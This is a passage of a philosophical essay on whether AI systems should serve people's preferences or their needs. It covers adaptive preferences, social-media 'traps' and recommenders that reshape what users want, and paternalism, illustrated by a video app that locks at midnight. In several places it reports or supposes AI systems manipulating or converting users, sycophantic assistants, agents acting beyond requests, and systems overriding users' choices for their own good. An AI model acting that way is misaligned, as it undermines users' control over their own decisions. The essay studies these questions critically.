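Adaptive preferences are preferences shaped by a lack of options. A person who has them may do exactly what she wants, but the want itself is the problem. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox changes his mind without choosing to or noticing.

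Sen thought that long deprivation affects people's judgments of their own lives in a similar way. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in that society. Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their situation before a government programme encouraged them to think about it. If an AI system had asked them before the programme to rank improvements to the village, they might have ranked clean water low.

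The preferentist can point out that the women's attitudes changed once they learned that their lives could be different, as a theory of informed preferences would predict. This reply is fair where the adaptation depends on ignorance, but the fox already knows what grapes are, so ignorance does not explain his change of preference. Similarly, a man who has been poor for forty years may read all about foreign travel and still not want to go anywhere, and more information will not show whether he is content or has given up.

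Adaptation is also often healthy. A dancer who injures her back and comes to love teaching has adapted to a lack of options, and nobody should try to restore her old ambition. Nussbaum distinguishes cases by what people have stopped wanting. Giving up a childhood wish to fly like a bird does no harm, but giving up the desire for health or physical safety is different. This distinction seems right, but it depends on a judgment about which things matter, and a person's adapted preferences can't supply that judgment. A needs theorist can say that clean water mattered because the women's bodies required it, whatever the women thought of it.

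Observers risk attributing too many preferences to adaptation. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected to treating women who live under restrictive customs as dupes. She described women in Old Delhi who disliked aspects of veiling but veiled anyway, partly because it brought them respect in their community. They had made a bargain and knew what they were giving up. A system that observed only their choices could not tell whether they had made such a bargain or had stopped wanting what they gave up, although one that talked to them might.

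### Other people's choices

People have preferences about other people's lives, and satisfying those preferences may not benefit the person who has them. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone meets a sick stranger, strongly hopes the stranger will recover, and never hears of them again. If the stranger recovers, that preference is satisfied, but the person who had it is hardly better off. The problem is worse when a father wants his adult daughter to marry a man of his choosing, because a system that served his preference would have to work against her.

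The usual reply is to count only preferences about a person's own life. This restriction works in the stranger's case, but the father would say that his daughter's marriage is a large part of his life. It could also exclude preferences important to a person's welfare, because what other people do often changes what is good for her.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found an example in social media. In experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, they measured the value of four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three situations. Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they were paid or asked to do. In the table, a positive figure is the average payment that users required to deactivate, and a negative figure is the average amount they would pay for the deactivation to happen.

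| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, after other participants at the university have been offered money to do so | $39 | $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |

The students valued both platforms highly by the usual measure, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have preferred that the platform not exist at their university.

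These answers are consistent. Let $u(1,X)$ be a student's utility from using the platform when a share $X$ of other students use it, and $u(0,X)$ the utility from staying off it. The student is in a trap when

$$u(0,X)<u(1,X)<u(0,0).$$

The TikTok averages imply that a user is better off on the platform than being the only one to leave, but would be best off if nobody used it. If nobody using it is worth $0, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24 and being the only one to leave is worth −$79. The $55 difference is what users required, on average, to leave alone.

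These results call for caution because the students had to imagine a mass deactivation that would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of their university, and because college students may care more than most people about being left out. The answers also depended on which question people were asked. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media*, a summary for policymakers, that 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, so the TikTok result is less certain than the 60% figure suggests. But general hostility to phone apps doesn't explain the findings, since only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps.

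Unlike the late-night viewer, these students need not be tempted or mistaken about anything. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that fully rational people can fall into such a trap. Each student is right to stay as long as the others do, so more information would not get them out.

The preferentist can still reply that the students do have a preference that shows what is good for them, since they want everybody to leave TikTok. Russell's definition includes this preference because it covers how people rank whole futures. This is a good defence of preferences as a target, but not of learning them from choices, because no student's viewing history includes a choice between a university with TikTok and one without it.

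### Preferences that the system changes

So far the preferences have existed independently of the system that serves them, but a recommender or chatbot can also change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Russell, shows what various alignment targets would reward when a system can do this.

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos, but a single one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who does. The first video is worth −100 to Bob as he is now. Each later one is worth +100 to the person he has become. Over three videos, the total is

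$$-100+100+100=100,$$

so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction as it occurs will convert him. Carroll and his co-authors think that recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time implicitly pursue this kind of total.

A rule that only Bob's original preferences count would hold people to whatever they wanted at the start. A therapy chatbot might go on encouraging a user's unhealthy ways of thinking because he endorsed them when training began. A system that follows original preferences may even have to change a person for the worse. Derek, another character in the paper, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

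Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by converting Bob |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Old wants become fixed, or Derek becomes a miserable poet |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop any better than that |
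| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system can often do little or nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The system uses clickbait and can't plan ahead |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than with no system | In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing |

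They doubt that any definition of optimal behaviour will resolve all these cases. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people without such a definition still manage to help friends whose wants are changing.

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence preferences and tries to limit how they do it. Its target is wellbeing, which includes both flourishing and satisfied preferences. One of its constraints compares how a person's preferences, $\theta_t$, would develop under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

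$$\sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the two and $B$ is the total influence allowed. A further limit applies to each step, so the system can't use up its whole allowance in one evening. The paper adds four other constraints. The person should endorse the outcome at the end, her short-term wants should not conflict too much with her deeper values, the system should not add to her factual errors, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

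The rule about factual errors would probably protect Bob. It would not help the woman if her app gradually gave her a taste for short clips, because this could happen without her believing anything false, and she might end up endorsing the change. Only the limit on influence might prevent it, and somebody has to choose the baseline and the size of $B$. The paper acknowledges that comparing a person with how they would have developed without intervention is inadequate if they were already heading into addiction, and that deciding which changes are improvements requires further normative commitments.

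### Is there an inner chooser?

Preferentists mainly reply to all these objections by making informed preferences the target. This works well for the woman who trusts in coffee. It works fairly well for weak self-control, because a calm and informed version of the person would advise setting a limit. It helps some people whose wants have adapted to deprivation. It helps much less when an app has changed someone's tastes, because both the old and new preferences may be informed.

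The economist Robert Sugden raised a more general objection in a 2016 paper with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux. They criticized economists who seem to picture a person as a rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the errors would leave the person's true preferences.

Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might want whichever is at the front, because seeing it makes it more appealing, and finding something appealing is not an error of reasoning. In that case he has no hidden ranking of cake and fruit to recover.

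A good deal of evidence suggests that preferences depend on context. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people expressed different preferences when asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference could not explain. Some of these inconsistencies are plainly mistakes. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Anyone who saw that the two figures meant the same thing would have a reason to reconsider, whereas the customer who takes the cake has no such reason.

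Sugden's objection is therefore most convincing for small choices, such as which video to watch next, where there may be no fact about what the person really prefers. It is weaker for stable preferences. Many people in the phone experiment kept their limits for weeks, in many moods and situations, and it would be strange to say they had no real preference for using their phones less. The objection also applies only partly to Fumagalli's modest version of informed preferences, which relies on preferences that people can actually form and does not suppose a perfect chooser inside them. But that version gives no guidance when a person would form no stable preference.

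In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. This argument does not support needs theorists, and it counts against any designer who overrides users on the grounds that they would "really" prefer something else.

Hausman accepts that people's preferences need correcting but denies that this requires an inner chooser. On his view, preferences are evidence of welfare and do not constitute it. When a thermometer hangs in the sun and reads too high, people correct the reading to learn the air temperature, without supposing that a truer reading is hidden inside the thermometer.

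The distinction between preferences as what welfare consists in and preferences as evidence of welfare matters most when a system can change what people want. If welfare is the satisfaction of whatever preferences a person has, making someone easier to please could make them better off. If preferences are only evidence, changing them may make that evidence unreliable, just as holding a thermometer in your hand makes it a poor guide to the room's temperature. A defender of informed preferences can avoid the first conclusion by not counting preferences produced by manipulation. But that requires a way to tell manipulation from teaching, and a person's satisfaction with the result can't distinguish them because either can leave a person satisfied.

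Hausman's view also has a drawback, since a designer needs some independent idea of welfare to say when preferences are bad evidence of it. Hausman thinks common knowledge is enough for many purposes, because nobody needs a philosophical theory to know that illness and loneliness are usually bad for people. That is convincing for serious harms, which are also what needs theorists care about most, but common knowledge helps much less in deciding whether an evening of clips is worse than an evening of films.

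### When preferences are good evidence

A person's preferences are the most reliable evidence of what is good for her when she is choosing for herself, has made similar choices before and soon finds out how they went. Someone who has seen a hundred comedies knows better than any designer whether she would enjoy another. Her preference is better evidence if it stays the same at different times of day and when the question is asked in different ways. By these standards, her choice of a comedy over a documentary at 8 p.m. is good evidence, but her choice to keep watching at 1 a.m. is poor evidence. A viewing limit that she set in the afternoon and has kept for weeks is much better evidence than that late-night choice.

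Whether a person's preferences show what is good for her depends as much on her options as on her judgment. If she has long gone without something, her not asking for it is little evidence that she doesn't need it. If all her friends use an app, her staying on it shows that she doesn't want to be the only one to leave, but not that the app is good for her.

The two economic studies mostly found a gap between what people do and what they would prefer on reflection or if others acted too. Neither identified people who, when calm and well informed, wanted something that would seriously harm them. These findings support using considered preferences as evidence of what is good for most adults in most everyday decisions. The case for looking beyond those preferences is strongest for people who have adapted to deprivation and for systems that shape their users' wants.

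A company's own records are least useful for detecting such influence. To detect it, the company would have to look at things it has less power to change, such as how well the woman sleeps, or compare her with similar people who never used the app.

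## Whether serving needs is paternalistic

Good evidence that the woman's late nights were harming her would not by itself give a video company the right to stop her. Many people think an adult's evening is her own business, even when she spends it badly. Critics suspect that a system built to serve her need for sleep could not take this view into account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* refines the definition of paternalism in two ways. The person's own good must be the only reason for the interference, and the person need not have refused it, because someone who never learns of the interference has not consented to it either. By this definition, an alignment target cannot be paternalistic in itself, because having a target does not interfere with anyone. A doctor, for example, can care more about a patient's health than the patient does and still accept the patient's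 refusal of treatment.

The objection must therefore concern what the target gives a system reason to do. Whenever a person would rather leave a need unmet, a system that aims only to meet needs does better at that aim by interfering. *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, by McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, gives defenders of needs a partial answer. A hunger striker who refuses food still needs it, but this alone does not settle what anybody should do. On their account, her need is a reason for her to eat, and a child's need is a reason for the parent who looks after the child to act, but a video company is not obviously in a parent's position towards its adult users.

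### The scholars' library

Griffin's example of scholars who would rather extend their library than get exercise equipment illustrates what critics dislike about putting needs first. A funder who always ranked needs above wants would have to buy the equipment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on needs, Griffin objected that the wellbeing at stake is the scholars' own, so they should judge how much their health matters compared with their other aims.

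Part of the explanation is that the scholars probably know more than the funder, such as which books they lack and whether they already walk to work. But even if the funder had their medical records and could show that the equipment would do them more good, insisting on it would still seem high-handed. Mill gave a reason when he wrote that a man's way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is the best in itself. An AI system that learned enough about the scholars could overcome their advantage in knowledge, but the decision would still belong to them.

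The example proves less than critics want, though, because the scholars would not be seriously harmed by lacking the equipment. If they were going hungry to buy books, a funder who offered meals instead would seem much less high-handed.

It also matters whose money it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism describes a father who leaves one child's share of the inheritance in a sibling's care because he doubts that the child can manage money. This hardly interferes with the child's liberty, because the child had no legal claim to the money. Likewise, a funder who spends money on exercise equipment takes something from the scholars only if the money belongs to them. In the same way, a video company that recommends nothing new after midnight is less intrusive than an AI agent that refuses to spend its user's money as she asks.

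### Who decides what people need

Claims about need also give power to whoever makes them. The political theorist Kenneth Minogue argued in 1963 that appeals to need are dangerous because the obligations they seem to impose can justify an ever larger government at the expense of individual freedom. Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus later described Soviet-type societies as a "dictatorship over needs", in which a ruling group decided what the economy would produce and who would get it. People received flats, heating and theatre tickets as favours the state could take back, not as rights. According to a review of their book in Partisan Review (1985), the three thought the bureaucracy had to be inefficient because its true aim was to put off satisfying the population's needs.

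It would be misleading to call this paternalism, which requires acting for people's good. The officials claimed to know what people needed but failed to provide much of it. The problem was that ordinary people had no way to dispute the officials' claim.

In *Thinking About Human Need*, Doyal (1993) concedes that "need" is one of the first words self-proclaimed authorities use to justify their power. The word is even more useful to them if people believe that only experts can identify and meet their needs. Doyal still thinks that universal needs exist and that people can know what they are.

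Democracies have a milder version of the same problem. Feldman, in *Needs*, summarizes the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that welfare bureaucracies interpret people's needs for them. Claimants have to describe their needs using criteria the bureaucracy has already fixed, often with built-in assumptions about gender. The bureaucracy then treats problems that society produced as private ones that call for therapy. An app could easily do something similar. If its wellbeing settings recognize only sleep, exercise and screen time, the woman cannot tell it that she looks after her mother all day and that the videos are her only time alone.

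Fraser proposed that people interpret their own needs and turn them into social rights. For an AI system, this would mean that users can see, dispute and correct the system's interpretation of their needs. A system that serves preferences requires the same safeguards, because a company that claims to know what its users want has a similar power over them.

### Four versions of the midnight stop

Critics who call serving needs paternalistic often treat very different designs as the same. For example, the video app could stop at midnight in at least four ways.

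| Design | What the app does at midnight | Does it interfere with her choice? | Has she consented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding something she wants | Locks until morning | Yes | No |
| Adding an option she did not request | Shows a "stop here" button beside the next episode | No | No |
| Changing a default | Turns off autoplay, so she has to tap to continue | Hardly, if she knows and can switch it back | No |
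| Holding her to her own limit | Locks, because she told it to that afternoon | Yes | Yes, though she may now regret it |

The lock is the clearest case of paternalism, though one could argue about whether it interferes with her. It differs from a cinema closing at midnight, which interferes with nobody, because the next episode is ready, she wants it, and the company withholds it only because it thinks she should be asleep.

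An extra button takes nothing away from her, but the app could still interfere with her if it asked every five minutes whether she was sure.

Turning off autoplay is what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a "nudge", a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing the incentives. Some critics object that nudges often work through bad reasoning. The woman might go to bed only because no new episode came on, without having thought about the morning. That is a fair description, but autoplay keeps her awake through the same inertia.

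A limit she set herself restricts her more than the default does, but it is easier to defend because she asked for it. So a designer who rejects the uninvited lock as paternalistic has no reason yet to reject the other three designs.

### What the replies cover

Doyal and Gough's theory can answer the charge of paternalism because it makes autonomy one of the two basic needs. An assistant that took over so many of its user's decisions that she could no longer make them herself would fail to meet her needs. So would one that kept her misinformed, since autonomy in their sense requires informed choices.

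But autonomy in their sense is an ability, and a person can have enough of it. A woman who finds her app locked one night loses one choice but keeps her ability to choose. Treating autonomy as something to promote can even justify interference. Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery because this would end their freedom, and the same reasoning supports banning drugs that destroy the mind. A designer could similarly argue that the lock protects the woman's autonomy because tiredness impairs her judgment. To prevent this, the designer would again need a separate constraint that protects her right to decide.

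Needs theorists also reply that people can take part in deciding what they need, and Braybrooke, Doyal and Gough all want this. The reply answers Minogue and Fraser well, since they worried about officials deciding for everybody else. It helps less when an individual is in the minority. If most users voted for a midnight lock, other people would still be deciding when the woman who voted against it goes to bed.

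Soft paternalism goes further in protecting individual choice. In Mill's example, a person is about to cross a damaged bridge. Suppose nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. For the woman who trusts in coffee, a soft paternalist would have the app tell her about the danger of driving tired, then play the next episode if she still wants it.

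*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) applies a similar idea to an AI system that manages recordings of a person's brain activity. The system might refuse to share the data with a company it rates as untrustworthy, even if the user has consciously decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. The paper calls this paternalistic and suggests that the system could warn the user or propose a less invasive option.

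Soft paternalists also permit interference when a choice is not fully voluntary, but voluntariness is much harder to judge than ignorance. At 1 a.m. the woman is tired and the next episode has started automatically. If that makes her choice involuntary, many ordinary choices are involuntary too, and soft paternalism would allow almost everything that hard paternalism does. It seems better to ask whether she makes the same choice when she is rested. If she does, soft paternalism requires the app to respect it.

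A needs floor that an informed adult cannot waive is hard paternalism. Its defenders could accept that label, as many people accept seat belt laws, or they could let people waive the floor by a considered decision. For sleep, allowing a waiver looks better, because most of the people the floor would help have never made such a decision, so it would still protect them. The case for allowing a waiver is weaker for a twelve-year-old. Mill put the burden of proof on those who favour interference when the person is an adult of sound mind, but on those who oppose it when the person is a child.

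People can also consent to guidance in advance. The guidance that Laukkonen and colleagues favour relies on such consent, and so did the phone limits in the experiment by Allcott and his co-authors, which users mostly could not override on the spot. But by midnight the woman may want to withdraw her consent. It is reasonable to hold her to it for one night, because otherwise she could never commit herself to anything. She must be able to change the limit for the next night, though, or a decision she made one afternoon would bind her every evening afterwards.

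Advance rules also have to settle decisions rather than postpone them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people set standing rules about what an AI agent could do. Most of these rules required the agent to ask them, so they had to make many decisions while it was working, and they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. The study concludes that permission is partly a matter of finding out what people prefer but "also a commitment-design problem". If the woman's rule is that the app should ask her at midnight, she has to decide just when she finds it hardest to stop.

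Many people never authorize any intervention, so some philosophers appeal to hypothetical agreement instead. They argue that because we know anyone can become depressed, we would all agree to short-term intervention to prevent suicide. This is persuasive for suicide but not for bedtimes, because plenty of sensible people would refuse to let anyone intervene in when they go to bed.

The last reply is that somebody has to set the defaults. When an episode ends, the app either starts another or doesn't, so the company will influence the woman whatever it does. The company could make every viewer choose, but Sunstein (2017) points out in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often do not want to choose, and that making them choose overrides this wish. Since some default is unavoidable, her need for sleep is at least as good a basis for it as the company's viewing figures. This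 reply does not justify the lock, which nobody has to build, or a default that takes ten minutes in a settings menu to undo.

### Whether informed preferences avoid the charge

Suppose instead that the app locks at midnight because a calm and well-informed version of the woman would want it to. This lock is just as paternalistic as one that protects her need for sleep, because it interferes with what the actual woman is doing, without her agreement and only for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one definition of "libertarian paternalism", the idea behind nudging, as influencing a person towards the choices "she herself would make under idealised conditions". The machine in Russell's assistance game has the same tendency, because it stops deferring to a person once her answers become too unreliable.

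The preferentist can argue that correcting a preference to account for information the person lacks usually leaves their ends alone, while a system that serves needs might overrule those ends. Weak paternalists interfere only with the means people choose. They would make a driver wear a seat belt if he cares more about safety than convenience but leaves it off. Strong paternalists also interfere with ends, so they would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really does prefer the wind in his hair to being safer.

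This is an advantage, but it shrinks as the correction becomes more ambitious. The idealized people in Yudkowsky's proposal could have goals that nobody alive today would accept. A system that acted on those goals would impose them on actual people.

Appealing to needs has the advantage of candour. If the company tells the woman that she needs more sleep, she can reply that she knows but would rather watch, and everybody can see what they disagree about. Her protest counts for little if the company instead tells her that she does not really want the next episode, because that claim is about what a better-informed version of her would want.

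Theories of need can lose this advantage. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse distinguished true needs from the false ones that consumer society creates. According to Feldman, he thought that individuals must determine their own needs, but only when they are free from repressive conditions. Until then, someone else can always claim to know their needs better than they do. A sleep target avoids this problem as long as the evidence for it is public and does not depend on a theory about the woman's true self.

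How paternalistic a system is therefore depends less on its target than on what it may do when the person disagrees. For example, a system that aims to satisfy her informed preferences and can lock her out is more paternalistic than one that aims to protect her sleep and can only turn off autoplay.

### When an AI system intervenes

A friend who takes the woman's phone away at midnight is also being paternalistic, but the woman knows who took it and why, and can ask for it back. Several differences between an AI system and the friend make the objection stronger for the AI.

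One concern is scale. Laukkonen and colleagues note that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. A rule that suited 99% of a billion users would be wrong for ten million people, some of whom work nights or are caring for a newborn.

Another concern is that people may not notice the intervention. A recommender could leave the most gripping videos out of the woman's feed after 11 p.m. They would still be available in the app, and she would see nothing to object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a nudge limits a person's autonomy if she would reject the influence once she knew of it and it would then stop working. Disclosing a nudge may not weaken it much. In a study of end-of-life care, a default worked just as well when researchers disclosed that they had chosen it because defaults are usually effective.

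AI systems can also have a great deal of information about the people they serve. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose, can correct for missing information and bias while respecting freedom of choice. His earlier *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that consumers care about different things, which is a reason to insist on a high degree of freedom. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is "that it works". Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended free choice partly by arguing that the chooser knows best. That argument no longer holds if a system can identify the woman's biases and predict what she will want next year, even if she keeps all her options.

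The reply is right about this part of the case for free choice, but Mill's other reason, that her life is her own, still applies however much the system knows. Detailed knowledge makes it more important that she makes the final decision, because a system that understands her well will also be good at persuading her. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers people's motivations from their everyday interactions, lists persuasion and surveillance among the system's risks. It also warns that AI systems often sound authoritative in ways that hide subjective judgments. It suggests letting people edit what the system proposes, or start with their own idea and have the system refine it.

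A system that acts on someone's long-term interests may also be acting on its own defaults. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) simulated votes on American policy issues. Some models acted as delegates and copied people's expressed preferences, while others acted as trustees and weighed short-term against long-term interests. The trustees that gave more weight to the long term came closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but leaned more towards the models' default stances where there was no clear agreement. This supports letting a system act on what is good for people where the evidence is settled, as it is on whether adults need sleep, and counts against it on questions like whether the woman should watch comedies or documentaries.

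Finally, most AI systems belong to companies, whose interests differ from the user's. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, warns that self-interested actors might use choice engines to exploit people's ignorance and biases. A video company has reason to underestimate how much sleep its users need, while a company that sells sleep tracking has reason to overestimate it. Neither would be purely paternalistic, since neither would be acting only for the user's good. This doesn't make their guidance more acceptable, because a user who accepts guidance from a benevolent adviser has not agreed to accept it from a company acting partly for profit.

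### What people accept

When asked in general terms, people say they want to keep control. In a survey reported in CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten respondents preferred an AI that asks before it acts in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if that makes it slower. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, respondents rejected influencing users' opinions more often than any other trait, with 18% opposed.

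Heavy-handed guidance may also fail in practice. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites older psychological work on reactance, people's tendency to resist when someone restricts their freedom. But it argues that deferring to users does not reliably make them better off either.

*AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. Those who felt more able to shape what the AI produced also felt more in control and reported larger gains in what they could do. This is only a correlation, and people who are good at using AI might well report both more control and larger gains.

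The ratings people give to conversations with AI are less consistent with a wish for control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent personal messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

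In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and a little over half chose the sycophantic one. In another part of the research, people talked with one such assistant every other day for three weeks, and the sycophantic one made dealing with other people feel like more effort. Most of these studies measure what people say they want or what they like at the time. None had people live with an assistant that refused their requests for their own good, so they don't show whether people would come to accept one.

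Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even with good intentions. They also allow that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they do not think deference is always harmful. This makes it harder to say what respect for autonomy requires. If the woman sincerely wants an assistant to choose her bedtime, it is also paternalistic for the assistant to make her decide on the grounds that deciding is good for her.

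## Whether needs can be identified

If the woman asks an assistant to choose her bedtime, it still has to determine how much sleep she needs. Defenders of preferences doubt that anyone can answer such questions well enough to build a system on the answers. Their doubts concern the idea of need itself, the lists of needs that theorists have drawn up, and how an outsider could know what a particular person needs.

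### Needed for what?

Brian Barry and the philosophers Antony Flew and Alan White held that a claim of need is incomplete unless it includes an end, because "A needs X" always means that A needs X in order to achieve some end, Y. Mary might need a hat, for example, to avoid sunburn. Barry concluded that needing something is not in itself a reason to provide it, because whether Mary should get a hat depends on how much avoiding sunburn matters. He conceded that people often leave the end unstated when everyone can guess it, as when it is health, but he thought the only interesting questions were still about ends.

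If Barry is right, "AI should serve needs" does not specify a target until someone says what the needs are for, and a company could choose almost any end it liked. Wiggins answered that the word "need", in its categorical sense, already includes its purpose, which is avoiding harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baby that needs its diaper changed. It would be bizarre to ask what for, and anyone who knows what babies and diapers are already knows the answer. The example doesn't settle much, though, since Barry could say that the end is too obvious to mention.

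Fletcher treats "needs" like "must". "Must" means the same thing in "John must tell the truth" and "what goes up must come down", but the standard is morality in the first and the laws of nature in the second. Similarly, "needs" always means that something is necessary by some standard, and the context shows which. The standard is not always somebody's goal. A triangle, for example, needs three sides but has no goals. On this account, Barry is wrong that every need is a means to an end, and Wiggins is wrong that the word has two senses.

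The dispute over the word "need" makes little difference to a designer. A needs theorist can accept Barry's analysis, state the end that a need serves, and argue that avoiding serious harm matters more than most other ends. But the theorist must then explain what harm is, and according to Colton, philosophers have not clarified that notion.

One of Fletcher's examples shows how hard it is to say how serious a harm must be before avoiding it counts as a need. Felipe has a very good life until he becomes ill. Without a transplant, he will have moderate pain for long periods, enjoy life less and be less able to pursue his projects, but he will survive and still be able to run his own life. He seems to be right when he says that he needs a transplant, even though he would stay above any minimal level of wellbeing without one. Fletcher finds it more plausible that people need whatever they require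 to avoid harm of any size. On this view, Felipe needs the transplant, but somebody with a headache also needs a painkiller.

People may well use the word that way, but that sense is too broad for a needs floor, which cannot give priority to every headache. Designers have to choose a threshold of harm and state it.

### Soper's dilemma

People who agree that needs are whatever is required to avoid serious harm may still disagree about what those needs are. The philosopher Kate Soper called this a dilemma in her review of Doyal and Gough's book. If a theorist says only that everyone needs whatever is essential to life and a good existence, few people will object, but the claim is too vague to help anyone plan a hospital. Adding detail makes a list of needs more useful, but also more likely to reflect the values of the theorist's own society. Soper imagines that a specific list by Aristotle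 might have included good meat, wine and leisure for male citizens, and something else for women and slaves.

The designer of the video app has the same problem. "Protect the user's health" is hard to object to, but it is too vague for an engineer to implement. "Seven hours of sleep in every twenty-four" is more useful and is based on research about human bodies. "Seven hours in one stretch, starting before midnight" is even easier to program, but it adds a custom that people who nap in the afternoon don't share. Doyal writes that many people have concluded from such difficulties that there are no universal needs, only needs that each culture defines in its own terms.

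Needs also seem to change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions computers, internet access, televisions, refrigeration and central heating as things people once merely wanted and now widely regard as needs. A sceptic might suspect that a need is only a desire that society now expects people to be able to satisfy, in which case needs would have no special moral importance.

Needs theorists reply that needs are universal and only the ways of meeting them vary from place to place. Everybody needs protection from environmental hazards, for example, but the precautions that protect the Inuit differ from those that protect people who live where mosquitoes carry malaria.

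Internet access is a good test of this reply. Suppose employers in a town advertise jobs only online, and the clinic takes appointments only online too. Residents without the internet may lose income and go without treatment. They need internet access, but only as a means to economic security and health care, which people needed long before the internet existed. The same reasoning does not show that they need a connection fast enough for high-definition films, even if all their neighbours have one. The sceptic's theory can't explain this difference, because people in the town may expect everybody to have both.

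A video editor in the town might need the faster connection for work. Braybrooke calls this an adventitious need because it comes from a particular project. He contrasts it with "course-of-life" needs, which people in a society typically have whatever their projects. A system that protects a needs floor for everyone would cover course-of-life needs and could leave adventitious ones to people's preferences.

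The reply answers much of Soper's dilemma, because the clinic's booking system is a local fact, not a local value. Anyone can check it, whatever they think of the town's way of life. But the distinction between fact and value is less clear for a teenager whose classmates arrange everything in a group chat. Whether being left out is a serious harm or a disappointment depends partly on how much social acceptance matters. Braybrooke lists social acceptance as a need and Doyal and Gough do not, so a designer would have to choose between their lists.

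A satisfier can also become necessary because institutions change around it. In *Human Needs and Political Judgment*, Hamilton gives the example of cars, which people at first only want. Governments then build motorways with money that could have maintained public transport, until people can no longer get around without a car. Hamilton therefore thinks that judging a claim of need requires looking at how the need arose as well as what it is for. In the town, the clinic could resume taking appointments by telephone, and residents would have less need of the internet. A system that treated the existing arrangements as fixed would help everybody get online without considering telephone appointments. Human and Watkins expect AI systems to create new needs as well.

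### Looking for universal needs in survey data

Psychologists have collected data to try to find out which needs belong on the list. Their best-known theory is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that everybody has three psychological needs. *Revisiting the Link between Job Satisfaction and Life Satisfaction* compares them to a plant's need for water and minerals. Autonomy is the perception that one's behaviour is voluntary and meaningful. Competence is feeling effective and able to manage difficult challenges. Relatedness is feeling connected to and understood by the important people in one's life.

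Doyal and Gough use "autonomy" differently from Deci and Ryan, to mean the ability to make informed choices. This matters for AI because a person who happily follows every recommendation an app makes could feel autonomous in Deci and Ryan's sense while losing the ability to make informed choices.

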